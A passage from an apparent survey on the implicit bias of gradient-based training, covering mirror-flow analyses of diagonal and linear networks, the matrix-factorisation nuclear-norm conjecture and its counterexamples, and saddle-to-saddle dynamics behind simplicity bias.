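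### How small the start has to be

The solution can approach the ℓ1 limit very slowly as α shrinks. For w₁ to be one hundredth of w₂ in the example, α has to be about 0.016. If the data point were (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the two inputs would be almost equally useful, and the same ratio would need an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues show that an α that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem is enough to get close to the ℓ2 solution, but some problems need an exponentially small α to get close to the ℓ1 solution.

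This matters for generalisation when the true function is sparse. If only r of d coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are random, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. A small start can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed. But zero weights are a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes, so training takes longer when it starts closer to zero. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the best choice is the largest starting scale α that still generalises well.

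Depth makes the transition faster. When w = u³ − v³, or any higher power, the limits are still the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but α only has to be polynomially small to approximate the ℓ1 norm. Surprisingly, the ℓ1 limit does not change with depth. With D > 2 layers, an explicit penalty on the squared weights would penalise the ℓ_{2/D} norm of w, which favours sparse solutions more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does. Classification with a logistic-type loss also leads to the ℓ_{2/D} norm. So with three or more layers, the squared loss and the logistic loss produce different biases, even when both start from very small weights.

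The relative sizes of the starting weights matter too. Suppose the weights behind w₁ start at 2α and those behind w₂ at α. For very large α, gradient flow ends at (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2), because coefficients with larger starting weights change more easily. For very small α, it still ends at (0, 2.5). In some other networks, the relative sizes matter even in that limit. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that deep diagonal networks, and two-layer ones of a more general form, minimise a modified ℓ1 norm when the starting weights are infinitesimally small.

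Researchers also use the diagonal network to study other questions, because its bias is known exactly. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains such a network on one task and then on a second. The weights learned on the first task are the starting weights for the second, and their relative scale can shift fine-tuning between the lazy and rich regimes. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) varies the initialisation scale to move between ℓ1-like and ℓ2-like regularisers and so study grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

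### The same transition in nonlinear networks

No exact potential is available for ordinary ReLU networks, but Woodworth and colleagues found the same transition in experiments. They trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying a standard random initialisation by α. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer on fixed random features gave 2.7%, so at large α the network did little better than a model that learns no features. A convolutional network on CIFAR10 behaved similarly. In all their experiments the standard initialisation, α = 1, gave good test error and lay just outside the lazy regime.

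They also fitted curves to a few points with a very wide, single-input network. At a small starting scale, the network joined the points with straight lines. At a large starting scale, it drew smooth curves resembling cubic splines, whose shape depended on how the scale was divided between the two layers. The straight-line solution did not depend on this division, just as the ℓ1 limit of the two-layer diagonal network does not depend on the relative sizes of its starting weights.

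These runs support the general picture, but the MNIST network was trained with mini-batches and a learning rate chosen separately for each α, so part of the difference in test error could come from step size or noise instead of the starting scale.

### When gradient flow becomes mirror descent

The diagonal network is one case of a general result. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers any model whose coefficients w are a function G of the trained weights. It proves that gradient flow on the weights is a mirror flow on w if G is a commuting parametrisation and meets some technical conditions. The potential depends on G and the starting weights, but not on the loss. For regression, the end point then follows from the potential, as it did for Q.

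G commutes if changing the order of updates always leaves the final weights the same. For example, if one loss pushes only w₁ up for a while and another then pushes only w₂ up, doing this in the opposite order gives the same result. The final w then depends only on the total push each coefficient has received, which is how mirror descent works, since it adds up the gradients and converts the sum into weights. In a diagonal network each coefficient has its own weights, so pushing one doesn't change the others and the order can't matter.

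The condition fails when coefficients share weights. For example, a linear network with a single hidden unit has w = (ab₁, ab₂). If it starts at a = 1 and b = (0, 0), pushing w₁ up with a constant gradient of size 1 for one unit of time, and then doing the same to w₂, gives w = (2.80, 4.32). The opposite order gives (4.32, 2.80). The order matters because the first push increases a, which speeds up the second.

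A smooth parametrisation G commutes when ∇²G_j ∇G_i = ∇²G_i ∇G_j for every pair of coefficients. Li and colleagues prove that a parametrisation must satisfy a slightly weaker condition if its gradient flow is always a mirror flow. Matrix factorisation, where a matrix is trained as a product UUᵀ, and the single-unit network above both fail this weaker condition. Li and colleagues also show that every mirror flow is the gradient flow of some commuting parametrisation, so in principle a designer could choose a potential first and then look for an architecture that produces it.

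### Fully connected linear networks

Breaking the condition does not rule out a simple description of where training ends. In a fully connected linear network, every hidden unit receives every input. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, find a potential for such networks when their layers start out balanced, which for the single-unit network means a² = b₁² + b₂². With L layers and a starting function w(0), gradient flow that reaches zero loss minimises

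V(w) = (L/(L + 1))·‖w‖^((L+1)/L) − w·w(0)/‖w(0)‖^((L−1)/L).

For L = 1, this is the rule that training ends at the solution nearest to the start. For L = 2, the flow in the single-unit network still changes ∇V along the data points, but at a speed that depends on the current length of w, so the order of pushes matters. The argument for Q still holds with a fixed set of training points, because it only needs the final ∇V to equal the initial ∇V plus a combination of the data points.

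In the example, ordinary gradient descent from (1, 0) ends at (1.8, 1.6). A balanced two-layer network that starts at the same function ends at (2.31, 1.35), closer to the starting direction. If the network starts at (0.01, 0), it ends at (1.12, 1.94), and the endpoint approaches (1, 2) as the start shrinks to zero. So a small start leads a fully connected network to the smallest ℓ2 norm but leads a diagonal network to the smallest ℓ1 norm. Lyu and Zhu argue from this that the diagonal network is a poor stand-in for the fully connected one. The difference is also a reason not to treat "small initialisation gives sparse solutions" as a general rule about neural networks.

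### One formulation for three architectures

The theorems so far each treat one kind of network. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, put fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks into one formula. With two layers it is

f(x) = v₁ᵀ M(x) v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are lists of the weights in each layer and M(x) is a matrix built linearly from the input. The architecture determines how x is laid out in M(x). Deeper networks have one list of weights for each layer, and M(x) becomes a tensor, an array with as many dimensions as there are layers.

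For two layers and a single training point they solve the training exactly. The singular values of M(x) set the growth rates. A pair of directions in v₁ and v₂ that belongs to a larger singular value grows exponentially faster, and a small start gives it more time to pull ahead. As α goes to zero, only the directions with the largest singular value count. For the running example this gives a different answer for each architecture:

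| Two-layer network | M(x) for x = (1, 2) | Singular values | End point as α → 0 | Norm minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | one copy of x for each hidden unit | 2.24, repeated | (1, 2) | ℓ2 |
| Diagonal | rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 and 1 | (0, 2.5) | ℓ1 |
| Convolutional | rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | (1.67, 1.67) | ℓ1 of the Fourier transform |

The convolutional network here has a filter as long as the input and treats the input as a loop when sliding the filter along it. Its largest singular value, 3, belongs to the direction (1, 1), so both coefficients are equal. The fully connected network is not biased toward any direction because its singular values are all the same.

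Yun and colleagues tested these predictions on the same data point with target 1 instead of 5. They initialised the three networks to compute the same function, using four random directions and three scales, and ran gradient descent with small steps for 5,000 iterations. The end points matched the predictions, and they depended less on the starting direction when α was small. The limits for target 1 are (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33). Gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign gradient descent reached the same three vectors on a plain linear model in the classification example, so changing the architecture had the same effect on the solution as changing the optimiser. The match for the convolutional network is specific to two dimensions, where the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier transform is proportional to the ℓ∞ norm.

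The theorems for more data and more layers need extra structure. The main theorem requires the singular directions of M(x) to be the same for every input, which holds for diagonal networks of any depth and for convolutional networks with full-length filters. Training then behaves like training a diagonal network on transformed inputs. In regression, it ends at the minimum of a function between a weighted ℓ1 norm and a weighted ℓ2 norm, depending on α. Yun and colleagues prove that the loss reaches zero for particular starting weights, whereas Woodworth and colleagues assume that it does.

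With three or more layers, how heavily the ℓ1 norm weights each coordinate depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights. In a three-layer diagonal network, if the weights behind w₁ start three times as large as those behind w₂, training leads to (5, 0), the opposite corner from (0, 2.5), even when the starting weights are infinitesimally small. This seriously limits the ℓ1 result, because random initialisation never makes all the weights equal.

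The framework also shows that a small change in architecture can change which solution training reaches. With a filter of length 1, a two-layer convolutional network trained to classify a single point ends at the ℓ2 solution, like a fully connected one. With a filter of length 2 on a longer input, it ends at a smoothed or sharpened version of the data point, which does not correspond to any commonly used norm. For classification in general, Yun and colleagues show that the networks with shared singular directions converge to stationary points of a maximum-margin problem with the ℓ_{2/L} norm. This result assumes that the gradient settles into a fixed direction. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly claimed to prove it without that assumption.

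### What is unified here

These results replace a list of separate norm biases with one calculation. For a suitable architecture and its starting weights, the calculation gives the function of w that training minimises among the solutions that fit the data. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are the two ends of one family of such functions, and the scale of the starting weights determines which member training minimises. This unifies the method for deriving the biases more than the biases themselves, because the function still differs from one architecture to the next.

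It also covers only norm biases in models that are linear in their inputs, at a vanishing learning rate. It doesn't account for flatness, because Q depends only on w and not on which u and v produce w. It also leaves out mini-batch noise, which does change the solution a diagonal network reaches.

Among the models the mirror-flow account is meant to cover, its largest gap is products of matrices. Li and colleagues show that training UUᵀ does not, in general, follow a mirror flow. But the fully connected network shows that ruling out a mirror flow does not settle whether some other penalty could describe where training ends.

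## Can every implicit bias be written as a penalty that training minimises?

The simplest way to unify the biases would be to find a single function R such that training always ends at the interpolating solution with the lowest R. In linear regression R is the ℓ2 norm, and in a diagonal network it is the potential Q for a given choice of starting weights. Products of matrices, where the mirror-flow account fails, became the standard test of whether the idea extends further.

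### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix's missing entries, gradient descent on a product UVᵀ starting from small values favours low rank, as the first section described. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that training with small enough steps from a start close enough to zero ends at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimising the nuclear norm tends to set many singular values to zero, just as minimising the ℓ1 norm sets many coefficients to zero.

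They proved the conjecture for the special case where all the measurement matrices commute (AB = BA for every pair). Each observation is the sum of the entrywise products of the unknown matrix X and a measurement matrix A. When the measurement matrices commute, the order of the training updates doesn't matter, as in a diagonal network.

The running example satisfies this condition. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, let the target be 5, and start X = UUᵀ at α times the identity matrix. Gradient flow keeps X₁₁ equal to √(αX₂₂) while X₁₁ + 2X₂₂ rises to 5. As α shrinks to zero, the final X₁₁ approaches 0 and the final X₂₂ approaches 2.5. This is the same sparse solution (0, 2.5) as before, and no matrix that fits the target has a nuclear norm below 2.5.

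For measurements that don't commute, the evidence was numerical. Gradient descent recovered a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. Gunasekar and co-authors also tested a grid of 150,000 small matrix completion problems, leaving out those with no valid solution. When gradient descent started from a small initialisation, the nuclear norm of its solution was so close to the minimum that numerical error could explain the difference.

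The result on a dataset of 100,000 film ratings fit the conjecture less closely. Training ended at a nuclear norm of 8,876, above the minimum of 8,391, and its test error was lower than that of the minimum-norm solution (0.263 against 0.288). This run only roughly approximated gradient flow, but some of the simulations also had visible gaps, and Gunasekar and colleagues accepted that the conjecture might need weakening.

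Later experiments gave more evidence that training does not simply minimise the nuclear norm. If it did, it would recover low-rank matrices only as well as direct nuclear-norm minimisation does, but *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that it did consistently better when data were scarce. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) reports the same for a model that learns from sequences of token vectors. With slightly more data than the minimum any method needs, gradient descent from a small initialisation recovered the target, while the minimum-nuclear-norm solution did not.

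### A counterexample, and rank instead

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) refutes the conjecture with a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix. The observed entries are 1 at (1,3), 100 at (1,4) and (2,3), and their mirror images. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal start instead reaches vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), which has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002.

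This happens because X starts near zero, where the loss is almost linear in X, so U initially follows dU/dt = QU. Here Q is proportional to the matrix of observed entries, with zeros for the unobserved ones. The part of U along Q's top eigenvector grows exponentially faster than the rest, so X is almost exactly rank 1 by the time it is no longer near zero. A rank-1 matrix can fit these data, so training ends there. When no rank-1 matrix fits, training moves on to rank 2, and so on. Li, Luo and Lyu show that, under some technical assumptions, this process matches an algorithm they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning.

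Rank cannot fully replace the nuclear norm, though. In the example, v = (a, 100a, 1/a, 100/a) fits the data for every a > 0, so infinitely many solutions have rank 1. Gradient flow reaches the one with a = 1, which happens to have the smallest nuclear norm. A greedy procedure also need not find the lowest possible rank, since finding it is computationally hard in the worst case.

### How fitting the data can drive every norm to infinity

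The counterexample rules out only the nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out all norms at once with a 2 × 2 matrix. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry z is missing. Every choice of z fits the data:

| Missing entry z | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
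|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Effective rank is a continuous version of rank. It is 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one of them dominates. In this problem the matrix therefore cannot have both a small norm and a low effective rank, so the value of z that training reaches shows which one it is biased towards.

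The determinant of the product matrix, W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁, equals z·0 − 1·1 = −1 at every exact solution. If the layers start balanced, gradient flow can't change the determinant's sign, because a singular value that starts above zero can't reach zero in finite time. So if the determinant starts positive, training can approach the exact solutions but never reach one.

When the loss is small and the determinant is still positive, W₁₁W₂₂ must exceed W₁₂W₂₁, which is close to 1. Since W₂₂ is close to 0, W₁₁ must be very large. If every observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, W₁₁ is at least 98. As the loss goes to zero, W₁₁ goes to infinity.

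If one entry of a matrix grows without limit while the others stay bounded, every norm of the matrix also grows without limit. The same holds for quasi-norms, which satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. So every norm goes to infinity here, even though solutions such as z = 0 have finite norm. Meanwhile, the smaller singular value goes to zero and the matrix approaches rank 1.

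A random start has a positive determinant with probability one half, since flipping the sign of one row flips the sign of the determinant. The theorem doesn't cover the other half of starts, even if the starting weights are scaled down, since that doesn't change the sign. The theorem also assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen prove only for two layers that start from a scaled identity matrix. In their experiments, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more layers.

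The divergence to infinity is not essential. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, training that starts from a positive determinant and reaches zero loss must end with z at least 100 and a nuclear norm above 100, whereas setting z = 0.01 would give a nuclear norm of 2.

This result rules out only norms and quasi-norms of the product matrix as penalties. It leaves open whether some other fixed function, perhaps one related to rank, could describe the outcome. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank minimisation is the better interpretation.

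### One ReLU neuron

For nonlinear models, changing the form of the penalty is not enough. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a single ReLU neuron with three weights, trained by gradient flow from zero. They set the ReLU's slope at zero to 1 because training would otherwise never start. The training points are (3, −1, 0) with target 16, (4, 2, 0) with target 18, and (0, γ, γ) with target 0, where they vary γ.

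The first two points force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The third point then has input γ(w₃ − 1), so the ReLU outputs the correct value, 0, for any w₃ up to 1. The set of solutions is the same for every positive γ, but gradient flow ends at a different solution each time, with w₃ about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

This happens because the third point is active early in training, when its output is positive and its gradient pushes w₃ down. Once its input turns negative, it stops contributing to the gradient and w₃ stays where it is. The size of γ affects how far w₃ moves before then.

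Now suppose training always ended at a minimiser of some function R of the weights. All of these end points, and the end point (5, −1, 0) for γ = 0, would minimise R over the same set, so R would be equal at all of them. Rotating the data rotates the end points, and scaling the targets scales them. So R must stay the same whenever we add to any vector w a perpendicular vector of a certain relative length. Two vectors of equal length that point in nearly the same direction can reach a common vector this way, so R can depend only on the length of w. Each addition also makes the vector slightly longer, so repeating it gives arbitrarily long vectors with the same R. R never decreases with length, because the starting vector always has the lowest R along the added direction. R must therefore be constant except possibly at zero.

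The theorem excludes every exact penalty that depends only on the weights, but it doesn't exclude an approximate one. With a ReLU, gradient flow never moves further away from any solution w*, so starting from zero its end point is at most twice as long as the shortest solution. In the example, the end point for γ = 5 is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution. Using the ℓ2 norm as the penalty therefore makes little practical difference here, even though it is not the exact rule.

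The failure depends on points switching off completely. Vardi and Shamir prove that gradient flow ends at the solution nearest to its start if the activation is strictly increasing, as with the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. For a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and an output weight, they argue, partly from simulations, that a penalty could only express that the two layers have equal norms.

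### SGD on convex problems

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) examines whether SGD has a penalty of its own that holds for any model. It studies stochastic convex optimisation, where every example defines a convex loss and the goal is a low average loss on new examples. SGD provably generalises in this setting, so there is generalisation for a penalty to explain.

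They start from two convex functions of two weights. The first is half the squared distance from w to the line of points (a, 1). The second is half the squared distance from w to the part of that line where a ≥ 0, measured in a skewed geometry with the matrix (1, ½; ½, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent on the first function ends at (0, 1). On the second, the first step is in the direction (½, 1), so the first weight increases, and with very small steps gradient descent ends near (0.19, 1).

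Both end points minimise both functions. A penalty that described both runs would need the same value at (0, 1) and (0.19, 1). But a strongly convex penalty, such as the squared ℓ2 norm, is lower between two points where it has the same value. The points in between also minimise both functions, so no strongly convex penalty can describe both runs. Dauber and his co-authors change where the second set begins and ends, and rotate it, to rule out every fixed penalty that is not constant away from zero, apart from some pathological functions.

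They then let the penalty depend on the distribution that the examples come from, but not on the particular sample. Strongly convex penalties still fail on some problems when the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples. The result for other penalties is weaker. On one such problem, so many solutions match SGD's on both training loss and penalty that matching it does not guarantee generalisation. *SGD* (2021), which studies the same setting, proves that for any penalty there is a convex problem on which SGD learns but minimising the training loss plus that penalty does not.

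These purpose-built problems are not neural networks. They rule out a universal penalty that depends on SGD alone, but still allow penalties that depend on both SGD and the particular model, such as Q for the diagonal network.

### Penalties that depend on the data or the path

If R may depend on the data without restriction, a penalty always exists. Vardi and Shamir point out that R could be 0 at the weights that training returns and 1 everywhere else. A penalty of this form exists for every algorithm but gives no predictions, so they propose looking for penalties that depend on the data in some simple way. Rudoler and colleagues fit such a penalty to a network after training, but they caution that a close fit alone does not show that the penalty would reproduce the network.

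*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) shows how a path-dependent penalty can exist where no fixed one does. Adam has a fixed penalty, the ℓ∞ norm, when its learning rate decays fast enough, by the theorems in the earlier section on small steps. Gronich and Vardi study constant and slowly decaying learning rates. For a homogeneous network of order L and a learning rate proportional to t^a, the behaviour changes at a = 1/L − ½. Above that value, which includes a constant learning rate for networks with three or more layers, they prove that any fixed penalty for a linear network with one unit per layer must be a constant function. For wider linear networks, they prove this for convex penalties, which excludes every norm.

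With these learning rates, the loss falls so fast that large gradients from early in training continue to dominate Adam's running averages of the squared gradients. The relative step sizes of the weights therefore settle at values that depend on early training. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a different fixed step size for each weight, and it converges towards KKT points for a weighted ℓ2 norm. The weighting comes from the running averages, so it is known only after training.

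Gronich and Vardi tested this on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 MNIST digits as even or odd. With a constant learning rate, they took the weighting from one run and used it to measure the margins of that run and four others. The run that supplied the weighting had the largest margin, but not when the learning rate decayed as t^(−0.7). This fits the theory, because a fixed ℓ∞ penalty applies under that decay.

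In both the ReLU and the Adam examples, the end point still depends on early training. Under ordinary gradient descent with a logistic-type loss, the direction of the weights eventually loses this dependence, which helps to explain why a fixed ℓ2 penalty describes the bias of so many classifiers. These include the nearly homogeneous networks that Cai and colleagues cover, though there the penalty describes the end point only in the weak sense of KKT points.

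According to the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026), implicit regularisation probably cannot always be described as minimising one simple function. For matrix products, the best description so far is of the path training takes, which starts near rank 1 and increases in rank only when this is needed to fit the data.

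## Why do networks learn simple parts of a task first?

The matrix products in the previous section start near rank 1 and gain rank only when fitting the data requires it. Many other networks also build up their function in steps, which is one meaning of simplicity bias. The term can also mean that the finished network relies on simple features. Evidence about the order of learning doesn't show whether that is true, because a network could learn a simple rule first and add complicated ones later.

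### A task with two modes

The data point (1, 2) with target 5 contains only one thing to learn, so we need a larger example to show an order. Suppose a network has two outputs and two training points. The input (1, 0) has target (2, 0), and the input (0, 1) has target (0, 1). Multiplying each target by its input and summing gives the input–output correlation, which here is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Each singular mode of this matrix pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are correlated in the data. One mode pairs the first input with the first output and has s = 2, and the other pairs the second input with the second output and has s = 1.

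A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x. If both matrices start out diagonal, each mode has one weight b in the first layer and one weight c in the second, and the network's strength in that mode is a = bc. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives

db/dt = c(s − a) and dc/dt = b(s − a).

If b and c start equal, they stay equal, and so

da/dt = 2a(s − a), which has the solution a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

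Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this kind of model in 2014. As Simon and colleagues summarise the result, the modes separate into independent equations if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, and the modes with larger singular values emerge first. In the two-mode task, with every diagonal weight starting at 0.001, training goes as follows:

| Time | Strong mode (target 2) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
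|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0004 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss falls in two steps. Between them it stays near 0.5 for a while, when the network has learned only the strong mode. A mode of strength s appears after a time of about log(s/a₀)/(2s), so a mode that is twice as strong appears in a little over half the time.

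The network learns the strong mode first because it multiplies weights together. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and both modes would always have covered the same fraction of the way to their targets. With the product, as in a diagonal network, a small lead compounds, and smaller initial weights widen the gap. When the strong mode is halfway to its target, the weak mode is at 0.001 if the weights start at 0.001, and at 0.04 if they start at 0.03.

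The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. Muon removes the strong mode's advantage because its updates have equal singular values. In the limit of small steps and without momentum, b and c grow at the same constant speed in both modes, so the weak mode reaches its target at time 1 and the strong mode at time 1.41.

In this task, the network eventually learns both modes, so the order doesn't affect the final function. The order does matter if training stops early, which researchers have suggested could help separate signal from noise. It also matters if the first few modes are enough to fit the data, as in matrix completion.

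### From saddle to saddle

The slow stretch in the table occurs near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. One saddle is where all the weights are zero, and another is where the network fits the strong mode exactly but the weak mode's weights are still zero. Training from small initial weights is slow near the first saddle, moves quickly towards the second, and slows down again there before the weak mode's weights start to grow rapidly.

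*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this picture to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. It defines a simple function as one that the architecture can express with few units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). Its explanation starts from the fact that a wide network contains all the narrower ones. Suppose a network with one neuron has reached its best fit, where its gradient is zero. Adding a second neuron with zero weights leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. With ReLU units, we can also make the new neuron a scaled copy of the old one and split the output between them. The best fit with one neuron is therefore a stationary point of every wider network, and usually a saddle.

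Training can also move between these saddles without using the network's full width. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving as if it had one fewer neuron. Similarly, neurons in ReLU networks whose weights are positive multiples of each other stay that way, and in linear networks any linear dependence between neurons persists.

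Random starting weights do not satisfy these conditions exactly, but in linear networks the data bring training close to them. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that if the weights start at a small random size ε, by the time their component along the strongest mode is of order 1, the rest is only of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. In the two-mode task with ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03. All the neurons line up with the same mode, so the weight matrix is almost rank 1, and each later escape from a saddle adds rank.

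In attention without the softmax function, differences in the starting weights separate the units, because each head's output is quadratic in its key and query weights. The equation dv/dt = v² is the simplest example. A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that starts at 0.008 is still at 0.04. One head grows while the others stay near zero, so the weights are sparse, and each escape from a saddle point adds a head.

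These two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the gaps between the leading heads are smaller when there are more random starts, but adding neurons to a linear network changed little. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau except the first from the linear network but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Plateaus also didn't require starting near a saddle. When a linear network started with large weights of nearly low rank, its loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus.

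The theory also predicts that some networks should not learn in this way. Tanh networks with small starting weights become nearly rank 1 at first, but training does not keep their weights proportional, so it does not guide them to the next saddle. Networks with large random starting weights begin too far from any of the special paths. A fully connected linear network with a single output needs only one hidden neuron to represent any function it can learn, so when trained on the point (1, 2) with target 5, for example, it has no intermediate saddle to visit.

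The results about stationary points and preserved weights are theorems that cover deep networks. The explanation of why training follows these paths is partly heuristic and covers two-layer networks. For deeper networks, the evidence comes mainly from simulations.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove a stronger result about the early training of two-layer networks with an activation very close to ReLU. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, they show that when training starts from tiny weights, each neuron at first moves independently of the others. The neurons that grow fastest turn towards the few directions in which their output agrees best with the labels, and the number of these directions does not depend on the width. In one experiment, the data formed four clusters in an XOR pattern, so no straight line could separate the two classes. Almost all of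 the network's 4,096 neurons ended up pointing in one of four directions, one for each cluster.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analyse how a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. Near zero the outputs are tiny, so only the slope of the loss at zero output matters. Under gradient flow, the weights first settle on a direction and then grow along it. For the direction of fastest growth, they prove that the second singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). The deeper layers are therefore close to rank 1, while the first few may not be.

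The bound is loose. In layer ℓ, it limits the singular values after the first to at most 8c/(√ℓ − c) of the sum of squared singular values, where c depends on the data and the escape speed. With c = 1, this rules out nothing before layer 81. Real networks appear to be much closer to rank 1 than the bound guarantees. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST digits, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second one appeared towards the end of training.

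The first layer can be an exception to the rank-1 pattern, as a small example shows. Take eight evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, and a three-layer network. If every layer has rank 1, the network acts like a single neuron. It escapes fastest by pointing at one data point, but it then also responds to the two neighbours, which have the opposite label, and its escape speed is 0.414. If the first layer instead has rank 2, with four neurons along the axes, the network can respond to just two opposite points with the same label, and the speed rises to 0.5. In experiments, gradient descent found this faster direction more often as the network got wider.

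Bantzis et al. propose measuring a function's complexity by its bottleneck rank, the smallest k for which the function can be split into two steps with only k numbers passing between them. They conjecture that bottleneck rank rises each time training escapes a saddle point. Their theorem covers only the first escape and assumes that training finds the fastest escape direction, though finding it can be computationally hard even in shallow networks.

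### Low-order statistics first

The theory above requires small starting weights. Experiments on ordinary networks measure the order of learning through the statistics of the training data. The mean is a first-order statistic, covariances between pairs of inputs are second-order, and patterns among three or more inputs are higher-order.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained image classifiers on real photographs and tested them during training on altered ones. One test used images edited to match the mean and covariances of another class. After about 1,000 of the 65,536 training steps, the ConvNeXt classifiers assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to that other class. Chance is 10%, and a good classifier should stick with the original class.

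In a second test, they generated images that matched a class's low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked early on images that matched only the means, and later and higher on images that also matched the covariances. Accuracy on both then fell, often to below chance, as the networks became sensitive to higher-order structure that these images lacked. So the trained classifiers did not rely only on the statistics they had learned first. On MNIST the decline was small, probably because means and covariances are enough to make recognisable digits.

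For text, Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of single tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes), pairs of tokens and so on are equivalent to statistics of increasing order. They tested the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on random text that matched the single-token frequencies of real text and on random text that matched its pair frequencies. Loss reached its low point earlier on the single-token text than on the pair text. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256, and the loss then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models it later fell again, apparently because they had learned to infer the frequencies from earlier in the same text.

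Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, went to higher orders. They built transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact at once, trained them on a collection of short stories, and sampled imitation stories from them. Models with two, four and six layers capture interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. They then trained a standard transformer with four attention blocks on the original stories and tested it on the imitations:

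| Imitation text with interactions among up to | Loss stops improving after about |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model learned in the same order, and its loss on the low-order text levelled off within 500 steps. The sampling method may have left traces of the real stories in the imitations, which would make the two more alike.

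Rende and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on artificial data with interactions among exactly four tokens. The loss paused at the level of the best two-token approximation and again at that of the best three-token one, much as it does when a network passes saddles. The loss of the GPT-style model trained on real stories fell in one smooth drop. So a network can learn simple parts first without visible plateaus in its loss.

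### Slowly varying functions first

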